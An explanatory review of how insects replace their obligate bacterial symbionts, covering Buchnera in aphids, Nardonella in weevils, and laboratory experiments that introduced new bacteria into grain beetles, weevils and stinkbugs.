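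### Changing the helper and keeping Buchnera

The Lachninae show most clearly that a helper symbiont can be easier to replace than *Buchnera*. These aphids first came to depend on *Serratia symbiotica* when their *Buchnera* lost genes for making riboflavin. Some species have since replaced *Serratia* with *Fukatsuia*, a *Sodalis* relative or *Erwinia haradaeae*, but all of them still have *Buchnera*.

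Some of these changes seem to be recent. In *Cultivation-assisted genome of Candidatus Fukatsuia symbiotica*, Patel, Chevignon and colleagues (2019) compared a facultative strain of *Fukatsuia* from pea aphids with the strain in the aphid *Cinara confinis*, which other researchers had reported to be a helper. The two genomes were very similar, and the helper showed no clear sign of having adjusted to its new role. They concluded that it had probably become a helper recently.

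*Erwinia* probably acquired its genes for making biotin and thiamin (vitamin B1) from a *Sodalis* relative that once lived in the same aphids. The thiamin genes later passed to *Hamiltonella defensa*, which some of the aphids now need as a third partner. *Serial horizontal transfer of vitamin-biosynthetic genes enables the establishment of new nutritional symbionts* (Manzano-Marín, Coeur d'acier and colleagues, 2019) traces these transfers and concludes that they enabled new symbionts to become established. A new symbiont can therefore arrive without some of the abilities its host needs, if it can pick up the missing genes from the symbiont it replaces.

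Meseguer, Manzano-Marín and colleagues (2017), in *Buchnera has changed flatmate*, found that changes of helper in these aphids were not associated with the aphids' ecological expansions. This fits the idea that a new helper mostly restores a service the aphid already had, rather than opening up new ways of life such as feeding on different plants.

Other sap-feeding insects have also kept one old symbiont while replacing a second. In cicadas, *Sulcia* has stayed while fungi have replaced *Hodgkinia*, and Manzano-Marín and colleagues cite mealybugs and psyllids as further examples. The second symbiont may be easier to replace because it supplies fewer nutrients. In most aphids with two obligate symbionts, *Buchnera* still makes nearly all of the essential amino acids, and the second symbiont makes one or two vitamins. A bacterium that can make riboflavin and biotin could replace the second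 symbiont, but to replace *Buchnera* it would also have to make enough of the amino acids for an aphid to grow and breed.

A shortage of candidates to replace *Buchnera* is a less likely explanation for its persistence. One candidate, *Serratia symbiotica*, was present in 77 of the 223 samples in the 2023 survey. The pea aphid also lacks an immune pathway that other insects use against Gram-negative bacteria, the group that includes *Buchnera* and nearly all other known aphid symbionts. Gil and Latorre note that this lets other bacteria enter without an effective immune barrier. Aphids therefore take in new bacteria fairly often but hardly ever lose *Buchnera* as a result.

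### The two groups without Buchnera

The first group is a single branch of the Cerataphidini, a tribe within the Hormaphidinae. It has lost *Buchnera* and instead has a yeast-like symbiont, a fungus that lives in the insect as single cells. Vogel and Moran sequenced the fungus from *Cerataphis brasiliensis*, an aphid they collected from palms in Florida. Its closest sequenced relatives are fungi that kill insects. The same is true of the fungi in cicadas, although the aphid and cicada fungi belong to different families. The aphid fungus and the one sequenced cicada fungus also have genomes of about the same size, each with around 25 million DNA letters and 7,000 genes.

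The aphid fungus has the genes to make all 20 amino acids found in proteins. *Buchnera* makes the essential ones but depends on the aphid for nearly all the others. The fungus can also build amino acids from ammonia or nitrate, use many kinds of sugar, and make its own membranes and cell wall. Judging by its genes, the fungus is a more capable supplier than the bacterium it replaced and needs less from its host.

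Like *Buchnera*, the fungus passes from mother to offspring, though Vogel and Moran could not rule out occasional transmission between unrelated aphids or through males. It lives both inside and outside the aphid's cells, but not in the specialised cells that house *Buchnera*, so it did not need those cells to take over *Buchnera*'s role.

The fungus also shows signs of decay. Its proteins have changed about 2.5 times as fast as those of one free-living relative, *Metarhizium anisopliae*, and about 1.4 times as fast as those of another, *Cordyceps militaris*. It has fewer genes than its relatives for transporting nutrients and causing disease. But it still has the genes for sexual reproduction and recombination, which could slow Muller's ratchet. Its repeated DNA has the marks of a defence that operates when fungi reproduce sexually, which Vogel and Moran take as evidence that this fungus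 occasionally does. However, most of the repeats are old, so the marks could date from before the fungus moved into aphids, and nobody has seen its sexual stage.

In the second group, the genus *Geopemphigus*, Chong and Moran (2018) found that the aphids have no *Buchnera* and inherit a different bacterium from their mothers (*Evolutionary loss and replacement of Buchnera, the obligate endosymbiont of aphids*). This bacterium, now called *Candidatus* Skilesia alterna, belongs to the Bacteroidetes, a phylum only distantly related to *Buchnera* (NCBI database, *Genome sequencing and assembly of Candidatus Skilesia alterna*).

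*Skilesia* has lost many of its ancestors' genes, and its genome is smaller than those of free-living Bacteroidetes but larger than those of other symbionts in the phylum. It has kept the pathways for making amino acids and vitamins, as *Buchnera* has in other aphids. So it seems to be partway through the same process of genome reduction.

As with the cicada fungus, these abilities are inferred from genomes. The aphids' survival on sap without *Buchnera* is better evidence that the supply is adequate.

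Gil and Latorre counted these two replacements in their 2019 review. Four years later, Manzano-Marín and colleagues reported only the same two, although they sampled 12 of the 23 living subfamilies of aphids. They confirmed that *Buchnera* was missing from *Cerataphis brasiliensis*. They also warned that their reconstruction left out some major lineages, including the subfamily Greenideinae and part of the Hormaphidinae. Those lineages could contain more replacements.

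### Exchanging symbionts in the laboratory

In *Changing partners in an obligate symbiosis* (2003), Koga, Tsuchida and Fukatsu tested whether *Serratia symbiotica* could stand in for *Buchnera* in pea aphids, which can normally live with or without *Serratia*. They used an antibiotic to eliminate *Buchnera* from aphids that carried both bacteria. Unlike other pea aphids without *Buchnera*, these reproduced, and *Serratia* moved into the bacteriocytes that *Buchnera* had occupied.

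According to Manzano-Marín and colleagues, the *Serratia* made up for the missing *Buchnera* for only 24 generations, and only in the laboratory. In aphids that still had *Buchnera*, *Serratia* suppressed the older symbiont and reduced the insects' growth and reproduction. The review *Ecological Mercenaries* (2025) also describes population-cage experiments in which aphids with protective symbionts produced fewer young than aphids without them. A potential replacement may therefore help its host most after *Buchnera* has failed but be a handicap until then, which would make it hard for the replacement to spread before the failure.

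*Serratia* partly restored reproduction, which a complete diet does not do, and this suggests two reasons aphids might need *Buchnera*. A symbiont inside the bacteriocytes may deliver nutrients to the embryos in a way that food cannot, or the aphid's development may require some bacterium in those cells. Either way, *Serratia* can partly fill the role, at least for a few generations.

Moran and Yun (2015), in *Experimental replacement of an obligate insect symbiont*, replaced one strain of *Buchnera* with another in pea aphids. They started with an aphid line whose *Buchnera* had a mutation that made it unusually sensitive to heat, used heat to reduce the number of these bacteria, then injected *Buchnera* from a different pea aphid line. In some descendants the new strain completely replaced the old one, and mothers passed it on stably. These aphids tolerated heat much better than aphids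 with the original strain.

The experiment broke a line of inheritance that had passed from mother to daughter for some 100 million years, and the aphids benefited. So a pea aphid does not need the particular strain its mother gave it. But the replacement was another pea aphid's *Buchnera*, with nearly the same genes and the same way of entering embryos, and the researchers removed the old strain and introduced the new one themselves. Koga's team tried a much more distantly related replacement, and it worked less well.

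### Is a helper the first step towards replacement?

Aphids may lose *Buchnera* in stages. A helper symbiont would first take over making one vitamin, then an amino acid or two, and eventually everything *Buchnera* still does. The aphid would never be without a supply of these nutrients, and a common companion like *Serratia* could become the new sole symbiont. Among the six lineages with helpers, *Periphyllus* looks furthest along in this process, since its *Serratia* makes tryptophan and histidine as well as vitamins.

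But biologists have not found a lineage in which a helper went on to replace *Buchnera*. The Lachninae have had helpers since an early ancestor and have changed them repeatedly, yet all the known species still have *Buchnera*. The two documented replacements, a fungus and a member of the Bacteroidetes, do not belong to any of the helper groups in the table. *Geopemphigus* belongs to the tribe Fordini. Manzano-Marín's team sampled Fordini and found a *Buchnera* with a fairly large genome, no helper, and no relative of *Skilesia*.

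Having a helper might also make replacement less likely, because once *Buchnera* and a helper share the work, each can lose genes that the other still has. The facultative *Serratia* of the pea aphid has a genome of 2.57 million letters. According to Gil and Latorre, the cedar aphid's helper strain has 1.76 million, and the strain in *Tuberolachnus salignus*, another of the Lachninae, has only 0.65 million. Helpers have usually lost the genes for making most essential amino acids, which they would need to replace *Buchnera*. A helper's best chance of taking over completely is probably early on, before it has specialised.

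The Cerataphidini complicate this picture. Manzano-Marín and colleagues cite work by Yorimoto's team on *Ceratovacuna japonica*, which belongs to the same tribe as the aphids with the fungus and appears to need both *Buchnera* and a helper bacterium, *Arsenophonus*. Many other aphids in the subfamily also carry *Arsenophonus*, so the ancestors of the fungal aphids could have had it too. In that case, the fungus may have replaced two failing bacteria at once, and acquiring the helper would have been a step towards replacement rather than the replacement itself. But *Ceratovacuna* could equally have acquired its helper after the two lines separated.

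Two cases are too few to test statistically whether having a helper makes a lineage more likely to lose *Buchnera*. Suppose it makes loss five times as likely, and 11.4% of lineages have a helper. About 39% of losses would then occur in lineages with helpers, and two independent losses would both occur in lineages without one about 37% of the time. So even if neither *Geopemphigus* nor the fungal aphids ever had a helper, the evidence would still be quite compatible with a fivefold effect.

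*Buchnera* and its successor probably overlapped whichever route the replacement took, as *Hodgkinia* and the fungi probably did in cicadas. The overlap can be brief if the newcomer can do the whole job from the start, whereas in a stepwise replacement a helper shares the work with *Buchnera* for millions of years. The fungus and *Skilesia* both have complete sets of amino acid genes, which fits a quick takeover somewhat better, because either might have lost some of these genes during a long partnership. No known aphid has *Buchnera* together with either newcomer, so the best remaining source of evidence is the closest living relatives that still have *Buchnera*. If these relatives share a helper that dates from before the replacement, the case for a stepwise route would be much stronger.

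## Why could weevils change symbionts when the old one did a single job?

Weevils, a very large group of long-snouted beetles, have a symbiont called *Nardonella* that is probably about as old as the aphids' *Buchnera* but does far less for its host. It seems to supply only tyrosine, an amino acid that beetles need in large amounts for their cuticle. Some weevil lineages have replaced *Nardonella* with other bacteria, and others have lost it. According to the single-function hypothesis, this happened because a symbiont is easier to replace when it does only one job that many other microbes could do.

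### A bacterium that makes one nutrient

Anbutsu, Moriyama and colleagues (2017), in *Small genome symbiont underlies cuticle hardness in beetles*, sequenced *Nardonella* from four weevil species. Each genome had only 200,000 to 230,000 DNA letters and 196 to 226 protein-coding genes. Some symbionts of sap-feeding insects have genomes this small, but they share the work with a second symbiont. *Nardonella* was the only major symbiont in the bacteriomes of all four weevils.

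Most of *Nardonella*'s remaining genes are for copying DNA or making proteins. It cannot make B vitamins and has almost no genes for producing energy. Apart from the genes for building its cell wall, only the set for making tyrosine looked nearly complete, and it lacks the gene for the last step. Weevil enzymes in the bacteriome carry out that step.

The team tested whether the bacteriome makes tyrosine by removing bacteriomes from larvae of the black hard weevil, *Pachyrhynchus infernalis*, and keeping each one in a drop of liquid. The liquid contained glutamine with a heavy form of nitrogen, which newly made amino acids would pick up. About half of the tyrosine released into the drop carried the heavy nitrogen, but hardly any of the essential amino acids did.

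The team then suppressed the bacteria in living weevils. Larvae reared at 30°C instead of 25°C had about 530 times fewer *Nardonella*, and their bacteriomes made about 150 times less labelled tyrosine. None of these larvae became adults, although the heat itself may have harmed them. The researchers therefore fed other larvae an antibiotic, which reduced *Nardonella* about tenfold. The bacteria partly recovered when the larvae stopped eating before pupation, and some weevils became adults. Many of these had reddish, crumpled or soft wing cases. The wing cases were thinner than normal, but their material was just as stiff in mechanical tests.

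Suppressing the weevil's own enzymes that finish making tyrosine had similar effects. The researchers did this with RNA interference, which reduces the activity of chosen genes. The bacteriomes then made much less tyrosine, and most of the weevils died as pupae. When they targeted only one enzyme, 10 of 25 weevils became adults, compared with 10 of 24 controls, but more of the treated adults had red or misshapen wing cases. The difference in redness was not statistically significant, so the evidence from the adults is weak. The fall in tyrosine production is stronger evidence that the host's enzymes matter.

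Anbutsu and colleagues suggest that the weevil uses this last step to control its tyrosine supply. *Nardonella* has lost the genes for regulating its own output, and the weevil needs far more tyrosine as a hardening adult than as a soft larva. This may also make replacement easier, because the weevil keeps its own enzymes if *Nardonella* disappears. A new bacterium could then supply either tyrosine or the substance the weevil converts into it.

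*Nardonella* also affects growth in at least one weevil. Kuriwada, Hosokawa and colleagues (2010), in *Biological Role of Nardonella Endosymbiont in Its Weevil Host*, used an antibiotic to remove it from West Indian sweet potato weevils, which then grew more slowly and weighed less. A shortage of tyrosine could itself slow growth, so this doesn't show that *Nardonella* has a second function. Antibiotics can also affect growth in ways unrelated to the symbiont. In the black hard weevil, treated larvae grew heavier than untreated ones, probably because the drug kept their artificial food from spoiling.

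### Which weevils have changed partners

Lefevre, Charles and colleagues (2004), in *Endosymbiont Phylogenesis in the Dryophthoridae Weevils*, examined 19 species from the group that includes palm weevils and grain weevils. All but one had bacteria in a bacteriome, and the bacteria fell into three separate branches. The oldest, *Nardonella*, had diversified along with its hosts after a single infection about 100 million years ago. Zhang, Browne and colleagues, in the preprint *Endosymbiont diversity and evolution across weevil tree of life*, later sampled 17 weevil subfamilies. They estimated that the partnership began 124 million years ago and found that weevils had lost *Nardonella* repeatedly.

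The DNA of the other two branches suggests that they arrived later. In bacteria long confined to insects, mutations tend to replace the DNA letters G and C with A and T, and selection is too weak to reverse the change. G and C made up 40.5% of the *Nardonella* sequences but more than 53% of the sequences from each of the other two branches. One lives in grain weevils of the genus *Sitophilus*, and the other in the genera *Diocalandra* and *Trigonotarsus*.

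In *Diversification of endosymbiosis*, Toju, Tanabe and colleagues (2013) identified another replacement. A bacterium called *Curculioniphilus* replaced *Nardonella* in *Curculio* and related weevils, many of which develop inside nuts and acorns. The researchers found *Curculioniphilus* in 27 of the 36 species they examined and concluded that some of the others had since lost it.

| Weevils | Symbiont found today | Likely history |
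|---|---|---|
| Black hard weevil, sweet potato weevil, red palm weevil | *Nardonella* | Original symbiont kept |
| *Curculio* and its relatives | *Curculioniphilus* in most species | Replacement, then some losses |
| *Diocalandra* and *Trigonotarsus* | A different bacterium | Replacement |
| Most *Sitophilus* species examined | Relatives of *Sodalis* | Replacement |
| *Sitophilus linearis* | None in its cells | Loss without replacement |

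Toju and colleagues counted two replacements of *Nardonella*, one in the *Curculio* group and one in *Sitophilus*. Adding the *Diocalandra* and *Trigonotarsus* branch brings the total to three, which is a minimum, as with the cicadas.

*Sitophilus linearis* was the only species without symbionts in the survey by Lefevre and colleagues. A microscope study, *Occurence of endosymbiosis in Dryophtoridae weevils*, also found no bacteria in its cells. This weevil develops in legume pods rather than cereal grains, which fits a prediction by Anbutsu and colleagues that weevils could easily lose *Nardonella* after moving to food rich in tyrosine.

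However, *S. linearis* may have lost a different symbiont. If the common ancestor of all *Sitophilus* species had already replaced *Nardonella* with a *Sodalis* relative, *S. linearis* must have lost that newer bacterium, which supplies grain weevils with vitamins as well as tyrosine. The loss would then show that a change of diet can free a weevil from a symbiont with several functions, but it would be weak evidence of how easily weevils lose *Nardonella*.

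### The new symbiont of grain weevils

*Sodalis pierantonius*, the symbiont of the rice weevil *Sitophilus oryzae*, has a genome of about 4.5 million DNA letters, roughly 20 times as long as *Nardonella*'s. Anbutsu and colleagues describe it as full of broken genes and short DNA sequences that have copied themselves throughout the genome. The genome has therefore begun to decay, but it is still about as large as a free-living bacterium's.

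*Weevil Carbohydrate Intake Triggers Endosymbiont Proliferation* (Dell'Aglio, Lacotte and colleagues, 2023) dates *S. pierantonius*'s replacement of *Nardonella* to about 28,000 years ago. The bacterium still has parts of a type 3 secretion system, which many disease-causing bacteria use to inject proteins into host cells. Genes for this system become active during metamorphosis, when the bacteria leave the larval bacteriome and colonise cells in the adult gut. Even so, *S. pierantonius* can no longer thrive outside the weevil's bacteriocytes.

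The date of 28,000 years is hard to reconcile with a single replacement in the ancestor of *Sitophilus*, because several species carry related bacteria and are unlikely to have all separated so recently. Toju and colleagues also found that the family tree of the bacteria did not match that of the weevils. A *Sodalis* relative may have replaced *Nardonella* much earlier, and some species may then have exchanged it for another relative, as cicadas have exchanged one fungus for another. In that case, the rice weevil's ancestors lost *Nardonella* long before they acquired the present symbiont.

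The review *What can a weevil teach a fly, and reciprocally?* reports that *Sodalis* in the rice weevil increases more than tenfold in the first week of adult life and is completely eliminated from the gut in the second. The weevil can live for months afterwards.

The rise in bacteria coincides with the hardening of the cuticle, so researchers had thought that the young adult needed so many bacteria to make enough tyrosine and phenylalanine. Dell’Aglio and colleagues tested this by removing pupae from wheat grains and controlling when and what the new adults ate. They divided adulthood into numbered stages, which lasted about a day each from stage 3 onwards. In weevils fed wheat from stage 3, the bacteria began to multiply rapidly at stage 4, peaked at stage 6, and were gone by stage 15.

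Delaying the first meal delayed the rise in bacteria. Pure starch, which provides almost nothing but carbohydrate, was enough to produce a normal rise. The team concluded that carbohydrate in the food triggers the bacteria to multiply, although the weevil's genes influence how many bacteria it ends up with.

The growing bacterial population can harm the weevils. When the researchers fed young weevils and then withheld food at stages 4 and 5, about 30% of those with *Sodalis* died. Withholding food caused no extra deaths in a line that had been free of the bacterium since a heat treatment in 2010. The bacteria may have used up energy that the weevils needed, or become harmful in some other way when food ran out.

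On a diet of starch alone, all the weevils without *Sodalis* died. Those with it survived and hardened their cuticles but produced no young. So the same symbiont can be a burden when food is scarce and essential when food is plentiful but poor in nutrients.

To test whether the rise in *Sodalis* was necessary, the team gave young adults antibiotics that allowed only a small one. On whole-wheat flour, these weevils hardened, survived and reproduced as well as untreated ones. On starch, their cuticles stayed about as pale as those of weevils without the bacterium, and more of them died.

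Grain weevils on whole wheat still need some help from *Sodalis* to build a normal cuticle, but not the large population that appears in young adults. The treated adults in the wheat experiment had carried normal numbers of bacteria as larvae and pupae, and could have stored some of the nutrients before the experiment began. When the researchers gave antibiotics from the start of larval life, the adults had pale cuticles even on whole wheat.

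*Weevil endosymbiont dynamics is associated with a clamping of immunity* describes how the weevil later recycles the bacteria through the programmed death of host cells and through autophagy, in which a cell digests material inside itself. Measurements showed that DOPA, which the weevil makes from tyrosine to harden its cuticle, rises while the bacteria are disappearing rather than beforehand. This counts against an earlier idea that a buildup of DOPA triggered the destruction. *Coordination of host and endosymbiont gene expression governs endosymbiont growth and elimination* found that the weevil's autophagy genes become more active from about the third day of adult life, before the bacterial population starts to fall, so the weevil seems to prepare for the destruction while the bacteria are still multiplying.

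This cycle is unusual even among related beetles. Most beetles with symbionts of this kind keep a small population in the gut throughout adult life, and the granary weevil, *Sitophilus granarius*, has a smaller and steadier population than the rice weevil. Maire, Chouaia and colleagues (2020) also found, in *Endosymbiosis morphological reorganization during metamorphosis diverges in weevils*, that the rice weevil rebuilds its bacteriome differently from the red palm weevil, which still has *Nardonella*. So the rice weevil's way of housing and destroying *Sodalis* may have evolved after *Sodalis* replaced *Nardonella*.

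### Does having one function make a symbiont easier to replace?

Anbutsu and colleagues give two reasons to think weevils could replace *Nardonella*, which supplied them only with tyrosine. Many bacteria can make tyrosine, so one that doesn't normally live in weevils could infect them and supply it if *Nardonella* failed. Some foods also contain enough tyrosine that weevils eating them wouldn't need a symbiont to supply it. By contrast, an aphid that lost *Buchnera* would need a new source of nearly all its essential amino acids at once.

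Candidates to replace *Nardonella* also seem to be common. Zhang and colleagues detected 44 kinds of symbiont across the weevils they sampled. Some individuals of the chestnut weevil *Curculio sikkimensis*, which depends on *Curculioniphilus*, also carry a relative of *Sodalis*. If such a bacterium can make tyrosine, it could become a replacement without first acquiring new abilities.

Sap-feeding insects with two symbionts offer some further support, since the symbiont that supplies fewer nutrients is usually the one replaced, as in cicadas. Gil and Latorre describe a subfamily of leafhoppers that likewise kept *Sulcia* but replaced the older bacterium *Nasuia* with *Baumannia*. Because both symbionts live in the same host, differences in diet or immunity cannot easily explain why one lasts longer. But the replaced symbionts also tend to have more badly degraded genomes, and this decay may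 matter more than how many nutrients they supply.

The weevil evidence has the same problem. *Nardonella* has only one nutritional function left because it has lost nearly all its other metabolic genes. Anbutsu and colleagues think this gene loss and the narrow function both contributed to the replacements. To separate the two effects, biologists would need to compare *Nardonella* with equally degraded symbionts that supply many nutrients, or with less degraded ones that supply only tyrosine.

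It is unclear whether weevils replace symbionts unusually often. About 70,000 weevil species and 5,000 aphid species have been described. If replacements were equally common per species, the two known in aphids would correspond to about 28 in weevils. The surveys described here document at least three in weevils, but they cover only a tiny fraction of weevil species. Because related species inherit the same replacement from a common ancestor, a proper comparison would count replacements per million years along each branch of the family tree.

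The four *Nardonella* genomes come from weevils that never replaced the symbiont. They show that a symbiont with one nutritional function can persist for over 100 million years. Two of the four hosts belong to the same group as *Sitophilus*, so the *Nardonella* of early grain weevils probably also supplied only tyrosine. But nobody can sequence the *Nardonella* populations that disappeared, which may have been in worse condition than the survivors.

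Insects have also replaced symbionts that do more than one job. Cicadas have repeatedly replaced *Hodgkinia*, which makes two amino acids and two vitamins, and two groups of aphids have replaced *Buchnera*. A narrow function might still make replacement more likely, but there are too few independent cases to say by how much.

Grain weevils may have changed symbionts because *Nardonella*, which made only tyrosine, did too little. *Sodalis* also provides phenylalanine and several B vitamins, which are scarce in grain. Anbutsu and colleagues think that tyrosine was the original benefit and that the weevils gained the others after changing symbionts. But if the ancestors of grain weevils had already moved to food that lacked vitamins, tyrosine alone would no longer have been enough. The replacement would then have met a new need, and would be little evidence of how easily another bacterium could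 take over the old job.

The dates do not establish whether the new symbiont or the new diet came first. Dell'Aglio and colleagues suggest that cereal-eating *Sitophilus* descended from weevils that lived in the cones of conifers and related plants, and probably moved into cereal stores as farming developed. Farming began roughly 12,000 years ago, so if *Sodalis* arrived 28,000 years ago, the new symbiont came before the new diet. However, the weevils could have eaten wild seeds before they lived in grain stores, and the date may apply only to the latest *Sodalis* to enter the rice weevil. A family tree showing the diets and symbionts of many more *Sitophilus* species and their closest relatives could help establish the order.

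## What must a newcomer do to displace an old symbiont, and has this been seen to happen?

Genomes and family trees show that *Sodalis* replaced an older symbiont in the ancestors of grain weevils, and that a fungus replaced one in a cicada. Nobody observed either replacement, and this evidence does not show how the newcomers got in or what happened to the old symbionts. Since 2022, several laboratories have tried to find out by putting bacteria into insects that do not normally carry them and following the results.

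Krüsemer and colleagues list four conditions for a complete replacement:

- The newcomer colonises the insect and persists there.
- Mothers pass the newcomer to their offspring efficiently.
- The old symbiont disappears.
- The newcomer provides a net benefit and takes over the old symbiont's role.

Transmission is a particular obstacle in animals. When a single-celled host such as a ciliate divides, the bacteria inside it can end up in both halves. Biologists have replaced symbionts in ciliates experimentally. An insect's eggs come from a separate line of cells, so a bacterium can spread through the rest of the body without reaching the next generation.

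Only the last condition concerns the host's welfare. A bacterium can meet the other three while making the insect worse off, as Krüsemer's team saw in a beetle.

### An intruder in the grain beetle

The saw-toothed grain beetle, *Oryzaephilus surinamensis*, houses its symbiont, *Shikimatogenerans silvanidophilus*, in four bacteriomes. The symbiont supplies prephenate, a precursor of tyrosine. The team chose *Sodalis praecaptivus* as the newcomer, which can live outside insects and grows readily in the laboratory. It is related to the rice weevil's symbiont, but only distantly to *Shikimatogenerans*.

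The researchers injected roughly 6,000 *S. praecaptivus* cells into the abdomen of each treated female, using a strain that makes a red fluorescent protein. Control females received salt water. A week later, all 297 surviving treated females glowed red, and none of the 305 surviving controls did. The bacterium had multiplied to around 15 million cells per beetle, as estimated from copies of one of its genes. It had spread through the blood, fat body, nerve cord and ovaries, and had reached the bacteriomes in smaller numbers.

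The team also found *S. praecaptivus* inside young egg cells, and mothers passed it to 93.75% of their offspring. Infected males did not pass it to their offspring or to their mates.

Infection harmed the beetles badly. Over half of the infected females had died by day 50, and almost none survived to day 80, when 80% of the controls were still alive. Infected females also produced fewer larvae, and their offspring grew into paler adults. Their paleness suggests a shortage of tyrosine, although their cuticles were no thinner than those of the controls.

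Meanwhile, the old symbiont was disappearing. The injected mothers still had *Shikimatogenerans*, but two of the 12 infected first-generation offspring that the team examined under the microscope had neither the symbiont nor any visible bacteriomes. In the third generation, all six infected specimens (five adults and a pupa) lacked it. All ten control beetles examined from the third generation or later still had it.

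This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If six of those 16 beetles had lost their symbiont for reasons unrelated to infection, the probability that they would be exactly the six infected ones is 1 in 8,008. But the six may not have lost it separately. The team let spare first-generation beetles breed together in boxes, and a mother without *Shikimatogenerans* cannot pass it on. If all six descended from one or two females that had already lost it, a single early loss could explain most of the result. Infection would still be the likely cause, but we would know less about how reliably it eliminates the old symbiont.

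First author Ronja Krüsemer says in the Max Planck Institute for Chemical Ecology's press release about the study, *Millions-of-years-old insect symbioses are surprisingly fragile* (2026), that the team had not expected such a fast and complete loss. The infected line ended when the researchers preserved all the remaining beetles for microscopy, so nobody knows whether beetles with only *S. praecaptivus* could have kept breeding.

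### How the old symbiont may have died out

*Shikimatogenerans* was still as numerous in infected first-generation adults as in controls, but many of its cells were swollen and irregular in bacteriocytes full of *S. praecaptivus*. Even the most normal-looking cells, the only ones measured, were at least 30% longer than usual. In neighbouring bacteriocytes with few or no newcomers, the old symbiont looked healthy. The damage therefore depended on what was happening inside each host cell, and a general weakening of the beetle would not explain it.

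Krüsemer and colleagues think the newcomer starved the old symbiont. *Shikimatogenerans* can make prephenate but no vitamins, amino acids, fatty acids or nucleotides, so the beetle must supply all of these to the bacteriome. An invader that reaches the bacteriome can use them too.

Gene activity gives this idea some support. In infected bacteriomes, the beetle's gene for converting phenylalanine into tyrosine was more active, as was another that may help make tyrosine from prephenate. This might be expected if tyrosine were running short. In *Shikimatogenerans*, the gene that responded most was one for breaking down the amino acid proline. Its activity rose about 1.7-fold, which would fit a shortage of amino acids.

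The beetle's immune system may also have contributed. Infection strongly increased the activity of genes for antimicrobial proteins in the bacteriomes. *S. praecaptivus* can resist several such proteins, whereas *Shikimatogenerans* has no cell wall to protect it. The experiment cannot separate starvation from immune damage, because both would have begun when the newcomer arrived. One test would be to provoke the immune response without adding a live competitor.

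The old symbiont, *Shikimatogenerans*, barely reacted, and none of its genes changed in activity by as much as twofold. It has lost the genes that bacteria normally use to switch other genes on and off, although it may have subtler means of control. Krüsemer and colleagues suggest that this loss left it unable to adjust when conditions in the bacteriome changed.

It is also unclear when in the beetle's life the loss occurs. *Shikimatogenerans* was present in normal numbers in first-generation adults but absent two generations later, which would make sense if it survived in the adult but failed to enter the eggs or establish itself in the embryo. Counting both bacteria in second-generation eggs and larvae would help settle this.

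### Why the beetles could survive without either supplier

*S. praecaptivus* persisted in the beetles, passed to their offspring and eliminated the old symbiont, which had supplied tyrosine. The newcomer provided no net benefit and apparently consumed tyrosine instead of supplying it, so for a time it was a parasite.

The beetles could survive this because the grain beetle, like many other beetles, can live in the laboratory without the symbiont that supplies its tyrosine. Under these conditions, it does not fit the press release's opening description of insects and bacteria so closely tied that neither can survive alone.

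This limits what we can infer about aphids and cicadas. A bacterium that eliminated *Buchnera* without taking over its role would usually wipe out the aphid line and itself. A host can lose its old symbiont before the new one becomes useful only if it can survive the interval. Krüsemer and colleagues make the same point and think this route applies mainly to symbionts whose benefits depend on circumstances.

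They also think that *S. praecaptivus* could eventually evolve to help the beetle. It passes only from mother to offspring, so strains that do less harm should leave more descendants. The outcome would depend on whether the bacterium improves before the infected beetles die out. The researchers plan to study how particular mutations affect both partners. Earlier work on a weevil suggests that a useful mutation can be simple.

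### The same bacterium in a weevil

*Rational engineering of a synthetic insect-bacterial mutualism* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes putting *S. praecaptivus* into the maize weevil, *Sitophilus zeamais*. When the team injected 33 adults, 28 became infected, but none of their offspring inherited the bacterium, although injecting adults later worked in the grain beetle. The team therefore injected eggs from weevils that had been free of their native symbiont, *Sodalis pierantonius*, since an earlier antibiotic treatment.

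In one batch, 58 eggs survived long enough for injection, 29 hatched, and six grew into adults, all of them infected. The team followed one line for ten generations. From the second generation onwards, only about half of the offspring inherited the bacterium, and the researchers kept the line going by choosing glowing weevils as parents. Without this selection, a 50% inheritance rate would leave about one descendant in a thousand infected after ten generations.

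The unmodified bacterium made the weevils' cuticles even paler than those of weevils with no symbiont, presumably because it used up their tyrosine. The team then deleted *tyrR*, a gene that limits production of tyrosine and phenylalanine. The modified bacterium released both amino acids, and larvae carrying it developed faster than those with no symbiont.

This is a net benefit only compared with having no symbiont. Larvae with the native symbiont developed faster still, and the modified bacterium only brought adult cuticles back to the colour of symbiont-free weevils. The researchers had also removed the old symbiont beforehand, so the experiment did not test whether the modified strain could displace it.

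A different single-gene change had the opposite effect. When Su and colleagues disabled a gene that *S. praecaptivus* uses to sense its own population density, the bacterium became lethal. Of 55 injected eggs, only one hatched, and the larva was uninfected.

The team also injected the unmodified strain into eggs that still contained the native symbiont. The two bacteria lived together, even inside the same bacteriome cells, and the injected strain did not displace the native one. The native symbiont still reached nearly all of the next generation, while the injected strain reached only 19% on average, compared with 78% in similar tests on symbiont-free weevils.

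### *E. coli* in a stinkbug

The stinkbug *Plautia stali* provides another test, though its symbionts, bacteria of the genus *Pantoea*, live in pouches of the gut rather than inside its cells. The mother smears them on her eggs and the hatchlings swallow them, so a new bacterium can reach the next generation without invading the ovaries, which Su and colleagues think is harder.

Hatchlings from sterilised eggs have no symbiont and die before adulthood. *Single mutation makes Escherichia coli an insect mutualist* (Koga, Moriyama and colleagues, 2022) reports that feeding these hatchlings ordinary *E. coli* let 5–10% become adults, compared with over 70% of insects with their native symbiont. The adults raised on *E. coli* were small and dark, but the bacterium had settled in the right part of the gut, and some mothers passed it on.

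The team then tried to make *E. coli* evolve into a better symbiont. They used a strain that mutates about 100 times as fast as normal because a DNA repair gene is broken. In each generation they chose either the first female to reach adulthood or the greenest one, since healthy adults are green. They ground up her symbiotic organ and fed the bacteria from it to new symbiont-free hatchlings.

Some of the 19 lines with fast-mutating *E. coli* improved. In one, the share of insects reaching adulthood jumped in the seventh generation, and in another it rose in the second. None of the 18 lines with normally mutating *E. coli* showed a similar lasting change. The experiment took nearly two years because so many insects died or grew slowly.

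The two lines had different mutations, but both disrupted the system that *E. coli* uses to switch to other foods when glucose runs out. Koga and colleagues put each mutation into ordinary *E. coli*, and either one alone helped the stinkbugs. They suggest that bacteria packed into the gut pouches are always short of food and waste energy by switching this system on. But the native symbiont has kept the system's genes intact, so it must have become a good partner in some other way.

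Wang, Koga and colleagues (2026) found in *Disruption of methionine synthesis repressor makes Escherichia coli mutualistic to host stinkbug* that disabling a gene that restrains methionine production also makes *E. coli* beneficial. *Reconstructing the Early Evolution of Insect-Bacterial Mutualism*, by Koga and Wang, describes another case in which *E. coli* helped the insects after losing an enzyme that breaks down tryptophan. Combining the two changes did not produce a proportionately larger benefit. In all of these cases, the bacterium already had the genes to make the nutrient and only had to make or keep more of it.

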